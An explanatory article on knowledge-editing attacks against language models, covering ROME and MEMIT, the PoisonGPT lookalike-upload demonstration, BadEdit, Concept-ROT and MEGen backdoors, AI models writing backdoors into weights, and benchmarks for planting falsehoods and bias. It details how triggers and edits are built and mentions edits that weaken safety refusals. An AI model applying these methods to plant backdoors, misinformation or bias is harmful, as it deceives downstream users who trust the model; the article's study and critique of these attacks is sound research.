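# Knowledge-editing attacks on language models: backdoors, misinformation and bias

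## What is knowledge editing, and how does it become an attack?

A large language model predicts the next word of a text, and it learns many facts during training. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a trained model will continue with "Seattle". That fact is stored somewhere in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. When such a fact is wrong or out of date, retraining the model to fix it is expensive. Knowledge editing, also called model editing, is a cheaper method that changes what a trained model outputs about a chosen fact without retraining it.

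An editing attack uses knowledge editing to make a model produce harmful output. The output might be false, biased, or produced by a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Attackers can use the same tools as researchers, who routinely test editing methods by planting falsehoods, because if an edited model's output places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, that claim clearly came from the edit and not from training. Such an experiment differs from an attack in what the editor does with the model afterwards.

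### The feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds the outputs of two components to them. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward layer (MLP in many papers) works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length.

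Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that this arithmetic is close to that of a lookup table. If we leave out constant terms, the layer computes FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V. Each row of K is a pattern that the layer compares with the input. The layer adds the corresponding row of V to its output in proportion to how well the pattern fits. To see whether the patterns mean anything, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model and found the 25 training passages that best fitted each one. Graduate students found at least one recognisable theme for every pattern. For example, one pattern responded to passages about television shows, and another to text that breaks off in the middle of a time range.

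The output side was messier. In the upper layers, the word that a row of V most favoured matched the actual next word of the best-fitting passage at most about 3.5% of the time, which is thousands of times better than chance but far less reliable than a dictionary lookup. A typical input also activated hundreds of rows at once. So "key-value store" describes the arithmetic well but the contents of a trained model more loosely. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the layer in these terms.

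### ROME: rewriting one fact

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, turns the analogy into a tool. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the layer's second matrix, W, as the whole store. The key k is the vector that enters W when the text mentions a subject, and the value v is the vector that W returns for it, so that Wk = v. (Geva and colleagues used "key" for a row of the first matrix. From here on the word has the ROME sense.)

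Meng and colleagues use causal tracing to find which layer's W to change. They run the model three times on the same sentence. In the first run, they add no noise and record every internal vector. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, "Space Needle", and the model then tends not to predict "Seattle". In the third, they add the noise again but restore one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

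The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring one vector, in a middle layer at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward contribution there accounted for as much as 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject just as the model finishes processing its name.

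The key k* for the edit is then easy to get. They feed the model short texts that end in the subject's name, with varied openings, and average the vectors that arrive at W. The new value v* takes a search. They look for a vector that, standing in for the layer's output at that token, makes the model predict the new answer, and they penalise candidates that change how the model completes "[subject] is a". The penalty is there so that a Space Needle in Paris is still a tower. No weight has changed up to this point. The last step changes W:

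W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The first bracket is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value W now gives. Multiplying that column of numbers by a row of numbers gives a matrix of rank one, the simplest change that can be made to a matrix, which is where the method gets its name. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use, so it summarises which directions those keys occupy. Nobody can list every key a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. Of all the matrices that send k* exactly to v*, W' changes the outputs for the existing keys least, measured by total squared error.

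Even the least change to W can alter what other keys return, as a small example shows. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that every key returns itself, and let k* = (1,0) and v* = (0,1). The gap is (−1,1), the denominator is 1, and W' has rows (0,0) and (1,1). The edit works, since (1,0) now returns (0,1). The key (0,1), at right angles to k*, still returns (0,1). But the key (0.8,0.6), which points in a similar direction to k*, now returns (0,1.4) instead of itself, because its output has shifted by four fifths of the change intended for k*.

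In general, the output for any other key k shifts by the same gap, scaled by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*), so C determines which other outputs change most. Suppose the existing keys had been one copy each of (1,0) and (0,1) and nine copies of (0.8,0.6). The same edit would then map (0.8,0.6) to about (0.61,0.79), a much smaller shift than before, but it would map (0,1), which was previously unaffected, to about (1.02,−0.02). The formula limits the change for keys in the common direction at the expense of those in the rare one. With only two dimensions, the change can't be moved to other directions. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so the side effects can be far smaller, but they are zero only for keys at right angles to C⁻¹k*.

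In tests on real models, ROME's edits spill over modestly onto neighbouring subjects. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 false statements, and tried ROME on 2,000 of them with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. (Open-weight means that anyone can download, change and republish the weights.) After the edit, GPT-J rated the planted answer as likelier than the true one 99.9% of the time, and 99.1% of the time when they rephrased the question. They also asked about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was true and should not have changed. GPT-J rated the true answer as likelier in 83.0% of these cases before editing and 78.9% after. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the false statement, did just as well on the direct question but cut the neighbours' score to 10.3%. These scores only compare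 the probabilities of two answers, which is an easier test than having the model write out the planted claim.

A ROME edit also works in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" are separate associations, and changing both takes two edits. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong with tests mostly on GPT-2 and some on GPT-J, adds that edits seem to attach to the subject's words more than to the concept. Changing a fact about "cheese" does not change it for "fromage", and describing a person without naming them mostly failed to bring up the edited fact.

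### MEMIT and the other kinds of editor

ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), writes thousands together and spreads the change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME forces the new value exactly, while MEMIT fits the new values by least squares alongside the old ones, and that this relaxation makes a batch solution possible. After MEMIT added 10,000 true facts to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the direct questions, and its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed (from 27.0% to 26.6%). Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row broke the model, leaving those two figures at 21.0% and 0.9%.

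ROME and MEMIT are locate-and-edit methods, which find the weights tied to a fact and rewrite them directly. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing, distinguishes two other families. Meta-learning methods such as MEND train a second network to predict the weight change that a new fact requires. This network has to be trained first, but editing is then quick. MEND takes under 7 seconds to edit ten facts in a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with almost 170 seconds for MEMIT. Memory-based methods leave the original weights alone and keep new facts in an external store that the model draws on. The paper includes in-context editing in this family, which just puts the new claim in the prompt.

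Editing the weights is usually the best option for someone who wants to pass off a doctored model as a normal one. The change is stored in the model file, adds no parameters and does not slow the model down. An external store of edits has to be distributed with the model, where a recipient might notice it, and a prompt edit requires control over the input to the victim's model.

### From edit to attack

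In the threat model for these attacks, an attacker downloads an open-weight model, edits it, and republishes it under a name and description that invite trust. Someone else downloads the copy and builds a product on it, and the product's users read the planted output. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data, the original developer's systems or the victim's computers.

The hard part for an attacker is getting people to download the edited model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) counted 2,107,935 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, so one more upload attracts little notice. To attract downloads, an attacker can choose a name close to a well-known one. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a Hugging Face account disappears, anyone can register its name and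 publish under it. Youssef and colleagues describe a third method, in which the attacker fine-tunes a model to summarise news better, truthfully advertises the improvement, and adds a few edits that bias the model politically. Hosting platforms built their safeguards mostly for another problem. As *DisarmRAG* (2025) notes, safe file formats stop a model file from running malicious code when it loads, but they don't protect against altered weights.

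Mithril Security, a company, publicly demonstrated most of this attack in July 2023. In its blog post *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin described using ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real EleutherAI, and imagined a school building a history tutor on it. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company publicized the demonstration. By then people had downloaded the model more than 40 times, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The model's page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention the planted falsehood.

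Mithril Security ended its post by inviting readers to join the waiting list for its product AICert, a tool to prove cryptographically how a model was made. Vice called the exercise a "promotional stunt" as well as a proof of concept. The edit was still real, but the company's commercial interest is relevant to how it presented the risk. In the post, it called the potential consequences "enormous" and wrote of "shaking entire democracies". Huynh, the company's chief executive, told Vice that the consequences of this particular model were minor and that the people who downloaded it had probably known what it was. Hugging Face's spokeswoman agreed that provenance is a key problem but said the framing worked as an advertisement.

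The claim about precision deserves the most suspicion. Huynh and Hardouin wrote that the model stays accurate on "all prompts except the target one", and their evidence was a 0.1% difference in accuracy between the edited and original models on one benchmark, ToxiGen. ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise toxic statements about groups of people. It contains nothing about astronauts or the space race, where the toy example suggests looking for unintended changes. The post's opening mentions "standard benchmarks", in the plural, and *DisarmRAG* repeats the phrase, but the post gives a result only for ToxiGen. Nobody seems to have published a closer test of the PoisonGPT weights. The closest evidence is the CounterFact result for the same method on the same base model, where about four in a hundred neighbouring answers went from right to wrong on balance. That is precise enough to get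 past a casual user, but less precise than Huynh and Hardouin claimed.

There appears to be no documented case of knowledge editing being used maliciously outside research. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, labels each entry as an exercise or an incident. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes the catalogue's data, lists PoisonGPT as an exercise. A second exercise, also from 2023, came closer to a real intrusion. A security researcher set up Hugging Face accounts that impersonated real organisations, and employees of those organisations asked to join, which would have let the researcher replace any models they uploaded. PromptRiskDB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* records that the researcher also showed how an off-the-shelf editing library could plant false facts in a Llama 2 model. The catalogue does list a real incident involving malicious models on Hugging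 Face, which the security firm ReversingLabs reported in February 2025, but those files contained ordinary malware and no edited facts.

It is unclear how reassuring this is. Malware that connects to an attacker's server gets caught because computers should not do that, but one wrong fact does not make a model stand out, since every language model gets some facts wrong.

### The case that editing is a serious risk

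Youssef and colleagues make a four-part argument. First, editing suits attackers. People with little programming skill can use the main methods through free libraries, and most edits need a single example, where fine-tuning needs hundreds or thousands. The edits are effective, carry over to rephrased questions, and leave most other behaviour unchanged. Second, researchers have already used editing to plant backdoors (for instance with BadEdit, a method designed for this), biases and misinformation in models, and to undo a model's safety training.

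Third, model-sharing sites let anyone publish a modified model without verifying how the publisher made it. Fourth, hardly anyone is looking for tampering. Users will attribute a strange answer to the usual unreliability of AI, and most relevant regulation deals with training and training data. Youssef and colleagues name the EU's AI Act as an exception because it requires measures against deliberate tampering with a model. They rate the people who build or fine-tune models as the least likely to be fooled. They consider the most exposed to be people who read a model's output second-hand, in a news article or a social media post, without knowing which model wrote it or even that a model did.

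The second and third parts are hard to dispute, but the first relies on scores whose weaknesses are documented in its own sources. Meng and colleagues warned in 2022 that the unrelated-fact test in zsRE, a popular question-answering benchmark, "is not a sensitive measure of model damage", because its questions cover a wide range of topics and damage tends to fall close to the edit. An edit can therefore look stealthy on such a test and still be visible to someone who checks closely related facts, though an attacker may not care if nobody does.

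Youssef and colleagues consider the objection that edits leave a model too damaged to use. The strength of this objection depends on the measured side effects of editing. They also consider two objections about the world into which the model is released.

Youssef and colleagues accept that most of the public uses ChatGPT, Claude and other services whose developers control the weights, which may mean that few people would ever encounter an edited model. But they argue that journalists and organisations with private data often prefer a model they can run themselves, that what these people publish reaches many readers who never chose a model, and that an employee with access could edit a proprietary model from inside. There are few figures on current use. *DisarmRAG* cites industry reports that roughly 15% of enterprise AI projects rely on open-source repositories on Hugging Face, a small but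 not negligible share. Download counts are a poor guide to the use of chat models, since by the same paper's analysis over 45% of downloads on the site are of text encoders, which are not chat models but turn text into vectors for searching and sorting.

Neither number directly measures how often people run copies from publishers they have no reason to trust. That figure would settle the objection, but nobody seems to have measured it. A company that downloads a model from its original developer is also using open weights, but is in no danger from a lookalike. The only data point from an actual lookalike is PoisonGPT's forty-odd downloads, and its maker thinks those were mostly by curious researchers. The reply therefore shows that a lookalike could reach many people, but it doesn't show that many people download them.

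The other objection is that editing adds no new kind of risk. Unedited models already repeat falsehoods and show biases, and attackers could plant backdoors before ROME was used for it, so anyone relying on a language model should already be guarding against these harms. Youssef and colleagues concede that none of the harms is exclusive to editing, but they reply that an edit can be more targeted and more severe than what a model picks up by accident. They add that many methods for detecting bias and misinformation search for systematic patterns, which a model with one altered fact may not show.

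A tougher comparison than the one with innocent models is with an attacker who skips editing and fine-tunes the model on lies, which has been possible for as long as there have been models to download. The 2022 results for GPT-J suggest that editing has some advantage over this. As above, plain fine-tuning on a single false statement badly damaged neighbouring facts. Limiting how far each weight could move spared those facts (78.6%, about the same as ROME), but the false statement then carried over to only 47.9% of rephrased questions, compared with 99.1% for ROME. These were simple baselines with one example each, and a patient attacker with more data could presumably do better. Editing achieved both properties from a single sentence, so it made an old harm possible with more precision and fewer resources.

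## How can an edit implant a backdoor?

PoisonGPT gave the planted answer to anyone who asked about the first person on the moon. A backdoor is harder to find by accident because it works only when the input contains the trigger, but this also means someone has to put the trigger there. For example, if a website uses a downloaded model with a backdoor to screen comments for abuse, anyone who knows the trigger can add it to an abusive comment, and the model will classify the comment as harmless.

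The classic way to plant a backdoor, BadNet, fine-tunes a model on a mixture of normal examples and examples that contain the trigger and a wrong label. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tried it in *BadEdit* on GPT-2 XL with SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. They wanted the model to classify every sentence containing the trigger as negative. This worked 73.65% of the time with 15 examples and 97.37% with 1,500. In every run, the model's score on CoQA, an unrelated test of answering questions about a passage, fell by roughly a quarter.

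BadEdit implants a backdoor by editing a model's feed-forward layers to associate a trigger with the attacker's chosen output, just as an ordinary knowledge edit associates a subject with a fact.

### Why one key is not enough

ROME can use a single key per fact because a subject's name produces a fairly similar key wherever it appears. But a trigger has to work in the middle of any sentence. Attention mixes information from the preceding words into the trigger's representation, and Li and colleagues point out that the resulting vector varies greatly with context.

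In the toy example of the ROME formula, an edit written for the key (1,0) applied four fifths of its change to (0.8,0.6) and none to (0,1). If those were the keys for one trigger word in three different sentences, the backdoor would work in the first, probably work in the second and fail in the third.

The opposite risk is that a careless edit could also change how the model reads ordinary reviews. The model has to connect the new output with the trigger alone, but a triggered review is mostly ordinary text.

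### BadEdit's two-part update

Li and colleagues start with 15 ordinary examples of the target task. They make a second copy of each, insert the trigger at a random position and change the answer to the one they want. Each triggered copy supplies its own key, taken at the trigger, and its own value, which they find by a search much like ROME's. The clean originals supply keys and values for the correct answers. The change to W is then

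Δ = R_b K_bᵀ(C + K_b K_bᵀ)⁻¹ + R_c K_cᵀ(C + K_c K_cᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K_b are the keys from the triggered examples, and the columns of R_b are the gaps between the values the attacker wants and the values W now gives. K_c and R_c are the corresponding matrices for the clean examples. C again summarises the keys already in use. As in MEMIT, the method spreads the change over several layers.

Each term is a MEMIT-style least-squares fit. The first moves the outputs for the trigger's many keys towards the attacker's answer, while C limits changes to everything else. The second moves the outputs for clean examples towards the right answers, to offset any damage the first might do to the same task. The method computes the two terms independently, so their sum only approximates the best joint fit.

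With a single key k and gap r, the first term reduces to r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + s), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k. The output for k then moves by a fraction s/(1 + s) of the gap, whereas ROME would move it the whole way. In the toy example s is 1, so (1,0) would end up halfway, at (0.5,0.5). But when k points in a direction that few existing keys share, s is large and the output moves nearly the whole way.

This may partly explain why common words made worse triggers. In tests of eight triggers on the sentiment task, the two everyday English words had success rates of 87% and 92%, while the other six exceeded 99%. Li and colleagues suggest that common words are harder to link to one output because the model has learned them so well and in so many uses.

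Finally, the attacker applies the edit in small batches, recomputing the keys and values each time. Li and colleagues found that the examples conflict when the edit uses them all at once. On a fact-completion task, four of the eight triggers never worked when the data was split into only two batches, but all eight worked at least 85% of the time with smaller batches.

### How well BadEdit works

On GPT-2 XL, BadEdit needed 15 examples and 120 seconds to reach 100% attack success on sentiment classification. Full fine-tuning on a poisoned dataset used 67,349 examples, took 7,780 seconds and reached 99.29%. So the gain is in cost and not in success. (The two minutes presumably leave out the work of estimating C, since Li and colleagues reused statistics that Meng and colleagues had already computed. An attacker could do that too.)

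In the other three tasks, the attacker wanted the model to classify news as "Sports", complete statements about people's native languages with one fixed language, and give a negative opinion of whatever the user asked about. Across all four tasks, with no examples in the prompt, the attack succeeded 96.40% to 100% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 96.92% to 100% on GPT-J.

Li and colleagues describe the side effects as minimal, and in one place write that the model's overall performance "remains uncompromised". Their first piece of evidence is weak because the unedited model had little ability to lose on the task. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL classified 57.80% of clean reviews correctly both before and after the edit. Labelling every review positive in this two-way choice would score 50.92%, only seven points lower, and several of the models damaged by fine-tuning got exactly that score.

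The few-shot test, in which the prompt includes some labelled examples, is much better evidence, because there the unedited model can do the task.

| Accuracy on clean inputs (%) | GPT-2 XL before | GPT-2 XL after | GPT-J before | GPT-J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, no examples in prompt | 57.80 | 57.80 | 64.22 | 64.33 |
| Sentiment, few-shot | 86.12 | 86.08 | 92.66 | 92.55 |
| News topic, few-shot | 61.23 | 60.91 | 68.90 | 68.87 |
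| CoQA, exact match | 44.50 | 44.30 | 55.60 | 55.50 |

These differences are tiny. Full fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's CoQA score to 31.60%, although any long training run on film reviews would probably have caused some of that loss, even without a trigger. Li and colleagues do not report how the edited models respond to words that resemble the trigger, where the arithmetic suggests that spillover would be worst.

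The backdoors also largely survived further training. After fine-tuning on the complete clean training set for sentiment, the trigger still worked 100% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 89.34% on GPT-J. For news topics on GPT-J, it worked 85.13% of the time. Success rates for backdoors planted by fine-tuning on the same 15 examples dropped below 45% in every case. A rare trigger helps a backdoor survive because clean training data almost never contains it, so the model has little chance to unlearn the response.

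Changing the label in the prompt from "Negative" to "Bad" cut the attack's success on the sentiment task from 100% to 61.49% on GPT-2 XL and 58.33% on GPT-J. Rephrasing the prompt while keeping the label lowered it by only about seven points. The edit seems to tie the trigger more to a particular output word than to the idea of a negative review, much as ROME edits attach to a subject's name more than to the concept. An attacker who can't predict how a developer will word the labels should therefore expect a lower success rate.

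Li and colleagues repeated the four tasks on three larger models, Falcon-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Success ranged from 91.59% to 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.17%. They write that success was over 95% throughout, which the 91.59% contradicts. The attack did considerably better on GPT-2 XL than on the 13-billion-parameter model when it had only 5 to 11 examples, so they infer that larger models need more data. They concede that their tasks were simple and that the method may struggle with subtler triggers, such as a grammatical pattern.

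### A subject as the trigger

An attacker who uses a strange word as the trigger has to get it into a sentence, where it can look suspicious. Using the text's topic as the trigger avoids both problems. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a quick move towards concept-based triggers in attacks that poison training data, too.

Grimes, Christiani and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-ROT*, applied this to knowledge editing. To get a key for a subject such as chemistry, they compare the model's internal vectors for prompts about chemistry with those for prompts about other things, and look for a direction that separates the two. They then make a rank-one edit with that direction as the key. If a chemistry prompt produces a vector with a large enough component along that direction, it receives enough of the change to set off the planted behaviour,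 whatever words it contains. The attack depends on this spillover onto similar keys, which would be damage in a fact edit.

Tests of the method covered eight concepts and three models of seven to eight billion parameters. A concept may be a less precise trigger than a word, because subjects overlap. A prompt about batteries may be partly about chemistry, for example, and whether it sets off the backdoor will depend on the prompts used to find the concept's direction.

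A backdoor triggered by a subject, such as chemistry, can reach many more people than one triggered by a secret word, because ordinary users will set it off without anyone tampering with their input. The drawback for the attacker is that a tester who happens to ask about chemistry will also set it off.

Researchers have also used edits to weaken a chat model's safety refusals when a trigger is present, as in JailbreakEdit and *DualEdit*.

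### Free text as the output

Most of BadEdit's targets were a single word or label. In *MEGen*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that still does what the user asks but works harmful content into its answer. When asked to summarise a news story about a former baseball player, one of their edited models began with a plausible sentence about him, then called him dangerous and said he should be arrested. In the version published in 2025, they argue that earlier work on yes-or-no tasks led people to underestimate what a backdoored model can do.

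Unlike BadEdit, MEGen uses a small language model to propose a trigger word that fits into the instruction, then selects the position where the word changes the meaning and fluency least. The edit is a MEMIT-style batch update. Its key covers both the trigger and the word before it, so the trigger alone should have less effect. The batch pairs this key with varied texts from the target task, for the same reason that BadEdit uses many sentences.

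Qiu and colleagues mainly tested Llama-2-7b-chat on sentiment, news topics, factual questions, summarising and picking out names. In the August 2024 version of the paper, an edit with five examples took about 37 to 68 seconds and succeeded on at least 93.99% of triggered inputs in every task. Without the trigger, the planted content appeared in at most 1.4% of answers. Using more examples did not reliably raise the success rate, which fell to 62.76% on factual questions with 30 examples.

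The scoring was somewhat generous. Qiu and colleagues searched the output for keywords, gave the failures to GPT-4, and then checked the remaining failures by hand, so the later steps could turn a failure into a success but not the reverse. However, the low rate on untriggered inputs suggests that the keywords seldom appeared by chance.

The claim of few side effects does not extend to a second model, Baichuan2-7b-chat. The trigger worked on 99.77% of sentiment inputs, but accuracy on clean inputs fell from 89.90% to 70.75%. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless write that the attack "continues to perform well" on this model. A user who compared the edited model with the original would notice the 19-point loss. However, further training on the sentiment data raised clean accuracy to 96.55%, and the trigger still worked 96.33% of the time.

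MEGen puts its trigger in the instruction, but in a finished product the developer usually writes the instruction. An outsider who can only submit a review or an article to be summarised would have no way to insert the trigger, a practical obstacle that these scores do not reflect.

### Language models that write backdoors

BadEdit, Concept-ROT and MEGen each rely on an editing algorithm that people designed. In November 2026, Wang, Lu and Li tried giving the whole job to a language model. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), they gave five general-purpose models the weights of a small neural network and a plain-language description of the backdoor they wanted. The editing model could inspect and change the weights by any method it chose, but it could not run the network, compute gradients or see examples of the task. The paper builds on work from the same month on "weight-space programming",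 in which language models read and repair networks' weights directly.

The three target networks were a simple network that recognises handwritten digits; ResNet-18, which classifies small photographs; and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion parameters, which sorted news by topic. For the two image networks, the trigger was a white patch in a corner. For Qwen, it was a word at the end of the article, meant to make the model answer "Sports".

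All five editors succeeded completely on the digit network, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so by changing only six numbers. Four succeeded on ResNet-18, but their edits reduced clean accuracy by very different amounts. Astra's edit lowered it from 91.96% to 90.53%, whereas DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's lowered it to 69.47% despite changing fewer weights.

Only Astra successfully implanted a backdoor in the language model. It changed 119,300 weights, about 0.02% of the total. The trigger then worked on all 1,710 test articles, and clean accuracy fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. Fine-tuning on poisoned data also reached 100% attack success, with slightly lower clean accuracy (94.02%). The edits by GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi-V3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Tencent's Hy4 left the attack success rate between 0.88% and 3.45%, compared with 0.94% before any editing.

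Doing this from the weights alone is impressive, but the Qwen test made the task easier by always putting the trigger at the end of the article, just before the fixed text that asks for the topic. An edit could therefore rely on the trigger's position. Wang and colleagues found a plan to do this in the notes GPT-5.6 Sol wrote while editing, but they did not establish that the edit worked that way. BadEdit's trigger, by contrast, could appear anywhere in the text. The Qwen model also had only half a billion parameters, a third as many as GPT-2 XL, the smallest model Li and colleagues attacked.

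The results also don't show how likely a new request is to succeed. Wang and colleagues lacked complete records of the editing attempts, so they could score the models that came back but not count refusals or failures. Attacks that human researchers develop with AI help may be a nearer prospect. Wang and colleagues describe Lazarus, a method from Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft Research, also from November 2026, which reprograms a few dormant neurons so that an AI agent takes malicious actions when it encounters a trigger. Lazarus is a specialised procedure, but a coding agent helped Zeng and colleagues find its central idea.

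## How well do edits plant false or biased claims, and what else do they change?

To spread a falsehood, an edited model has to repeat it when people ask about the subject in their own words. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether edited models do this, using five chat models of seven to eight billion parameters. They compared ROME, single-layer fine-tuning and in-context editing.

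The EditAttack dataset began with false claims that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote after its safety training was bypassed. People and stronger models then picked out the misleading ones. The dataset has 868 "commonsense" falsehoods, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", and 100 "long-tail" falsehoods built on specialist terms, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination". The experiments used 100 of the commonsense falsehoods.

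Edit success is the share of direct questions ("What do vaccines contain?") that the model answered with the planted claim, as judged by GPT-4. Portability is the same share when the question uses another name for the subject ("What do immunizations contain?"). The results for ROME were:

| ROME, % of questions | Commonsense: edit success | Commonsense: portability | Long-tail: edit success | Long-tail: portability |
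|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90 | 72 | 52 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85 | 55 | 83 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 73 | 53 | 58 | 13 |
| Vicuna 7B | 75 | 49 | 80 | 13 |
| Alpaca 7B | 45 | 23 | 53 | 6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that long-tail falsehoods are harder to plant. This is clearly true of portability, which was lower for long-tail claims in all 15 combinations of model and method. It is much less clear for edit success, which was higher for long-tail claims in six of the 15. The wording of the questions may also explain some of the portability gap. The question about vaccines calls them "immunizations", a fair synonym, but the one about tachyons asks what "hypothetical particles" decay into, which is a much wider category.

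The test also favored the attacker. The models were told to answer with only a word or short phrase, so they couldn't hedge, and some questions assumed part of the falsehood. For example, when asked what breast milk cures, Llama 3 8B answered "Nothing" before the edit and "pink eye" after it. A real user would usually get a longer answer, and these scores don't show whether the planted claim would still appear in one.

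In-context editing had the highest edit success for commonsense claims on four of the five models (94% to 99%), but reached only 76% on Llama 3 8B. It puts the claim in the prompt, so it leaves no altered model to pass on. The figures for ROME and fine-tuning are therefore more relevant to someone worried about downloading a doctored model. Fine-tuning was inconsistent, with 88% edit success on Llama 3 8B and 29% on Mistral v0.1.

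### What one biased sentence does

The bias tests use questions from BBQ, a benchmark in which the context doesn't settle the answer. In one example, a girl and a boy join a maths class, and the model has to give the gender of the poor performer. The right answer is "unknown". Chen and colleagues planted sentences such as "Poor performer in math is female" and asked again.

Editing Llama 3 8B with ROME raised the share of planted answers from 44% to 92% for gender and from 14.8% to 100% for race. The samples were small, with 25 sentences for gender and 27 for race, so one answer changes the share by about four percentage points. The gender edits often failed when the question was reworded as "male or female?". On Vicuna, edit success was 96% for the original question and 24% for the reworded one.

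More surprisingly, Chen and colleagues claim that planting a single biased sentence makes a model more biased about other groups too. For each of five kinds of bias, they planted five sentences, one at a time, and averaged the effect on questions about all five kinds. The table below shows some of the averages for Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, taken from the 2026 version of *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, with standard deviations from the 2024 version in brackets.

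| Bias score (%) on questions about | Before editing | After a gender sentence | After a race sentence | After a disability sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.8 | 86.4 (9.7) | 89.6 (4.8) | 74.4 (13.1) |
| Race | 29.6 | 51.1 (11.6) | 60.7 (14.9) | 43.0 (5.5) |
| Religion | 68.0 | 76.0 (5.7) | 79.2 (7.3) | 69.6 (2.0) |
| Sexual orientation | 59.9 | 76.0 (5.1) | 80.8 (1.6) | 76.8 (5.3) |
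| Disability | 78.7 | 77.6 (10.3) | 80.0 (9.8) | 72.0 (10.7) |

The spread looks real, since 22 of the 25 averages for ROME went up when the religion and sexual-orientation sentences are included. But the size of the effect depends heavily on which sentence the attacker plants. The three averages that fell were all for disability questions, and even planting a stereotype about disabled people lowered the disability score. Fine-tuning also raised most of the scores, while in-context editing barely changed them.

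Chen and colleagues call this a "catastrophic" loss of fairness, which seems too strong because their bias score counts every answer other than "unknown" as biased, including guesses that go against the stereotype. Each edit teaches the model to name a group where it should have said "unknown", so the edit may mostly have weakened the model's habit of declining to guess. For instance, after an edit about secretaries being women, Llama 3 8B changed its answer from "Neither" to "Husband" when asked which spouse was abusive. A model that guesses more readily about who committed a crime is still worse than one that doesn't. But to show that prejudice against one group spreads to others, the researchers would need to count stereotyped guesses separately or compare with an edit that plants a harmless definite answer, and they report neither.

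### Repeating a claim and reasoning from it

A model that has fully learned a false fact should also draw conclusions from it. If an edit teaches the model that the Space Needle is in Paris, the model should also answer "France" when asked which country the Space Needle is in. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "multi-hop" questions, which take two to four reasoning steps. The benchmark combines EditAttack with several older datasets.

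On single questions in EditRisk-Bench, ROME raised edit success on Llama 3 8B from 22.0% to 99.1%, and portability from 22.1% to 58.4%. The starting figures are strangely high for an unedited model. In Chen and colleagues' test, Llama 3 8B gave the planted commonsense answer only about 1% of the time before editing. The most likely explanation is that EditRisk-Bench gives credit for partial matches, in which case 99.1% somewhat overstates how often the edits succeeded.

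On multi-hop questions, ROME planted the facts in Llama 3 8B every time, but accuracy on the final answers rose only from 15.6% to 21.0%. On Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 16.7% to 18.3%. The scoring was also lenient here, since Mao and colleagues counted a question as correct if the model got any one of its paraphrases right.

Part of this shortfall arises because the edited Llama model often lacked other facts it needed, not because it failed to reason from the planted one. It answered only 59.4% of the individual steps correctly when asked about them separately. Still, the gap between 59.4% and 21.0% is large. Models can do much better when the false claim is in the prompt. GPT-4 reached 69.5% with PokeMQA, an in-context method designed for multi-hop questions. So the weakness seems to lie more in how ROME stores the claim than in language models' ability to use a false premise.

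Mao and colleagues also report that plausible updates are easier to edit into models than arbitrary falsehoods. ROME's multi-hop accuracy on Llama 3 8B was 45.6% for edits based on real-world changes. The comparison is weak evidence, because 76% of the questions about real changes take only two steps, compared with 38% of the questions about falsehoods.

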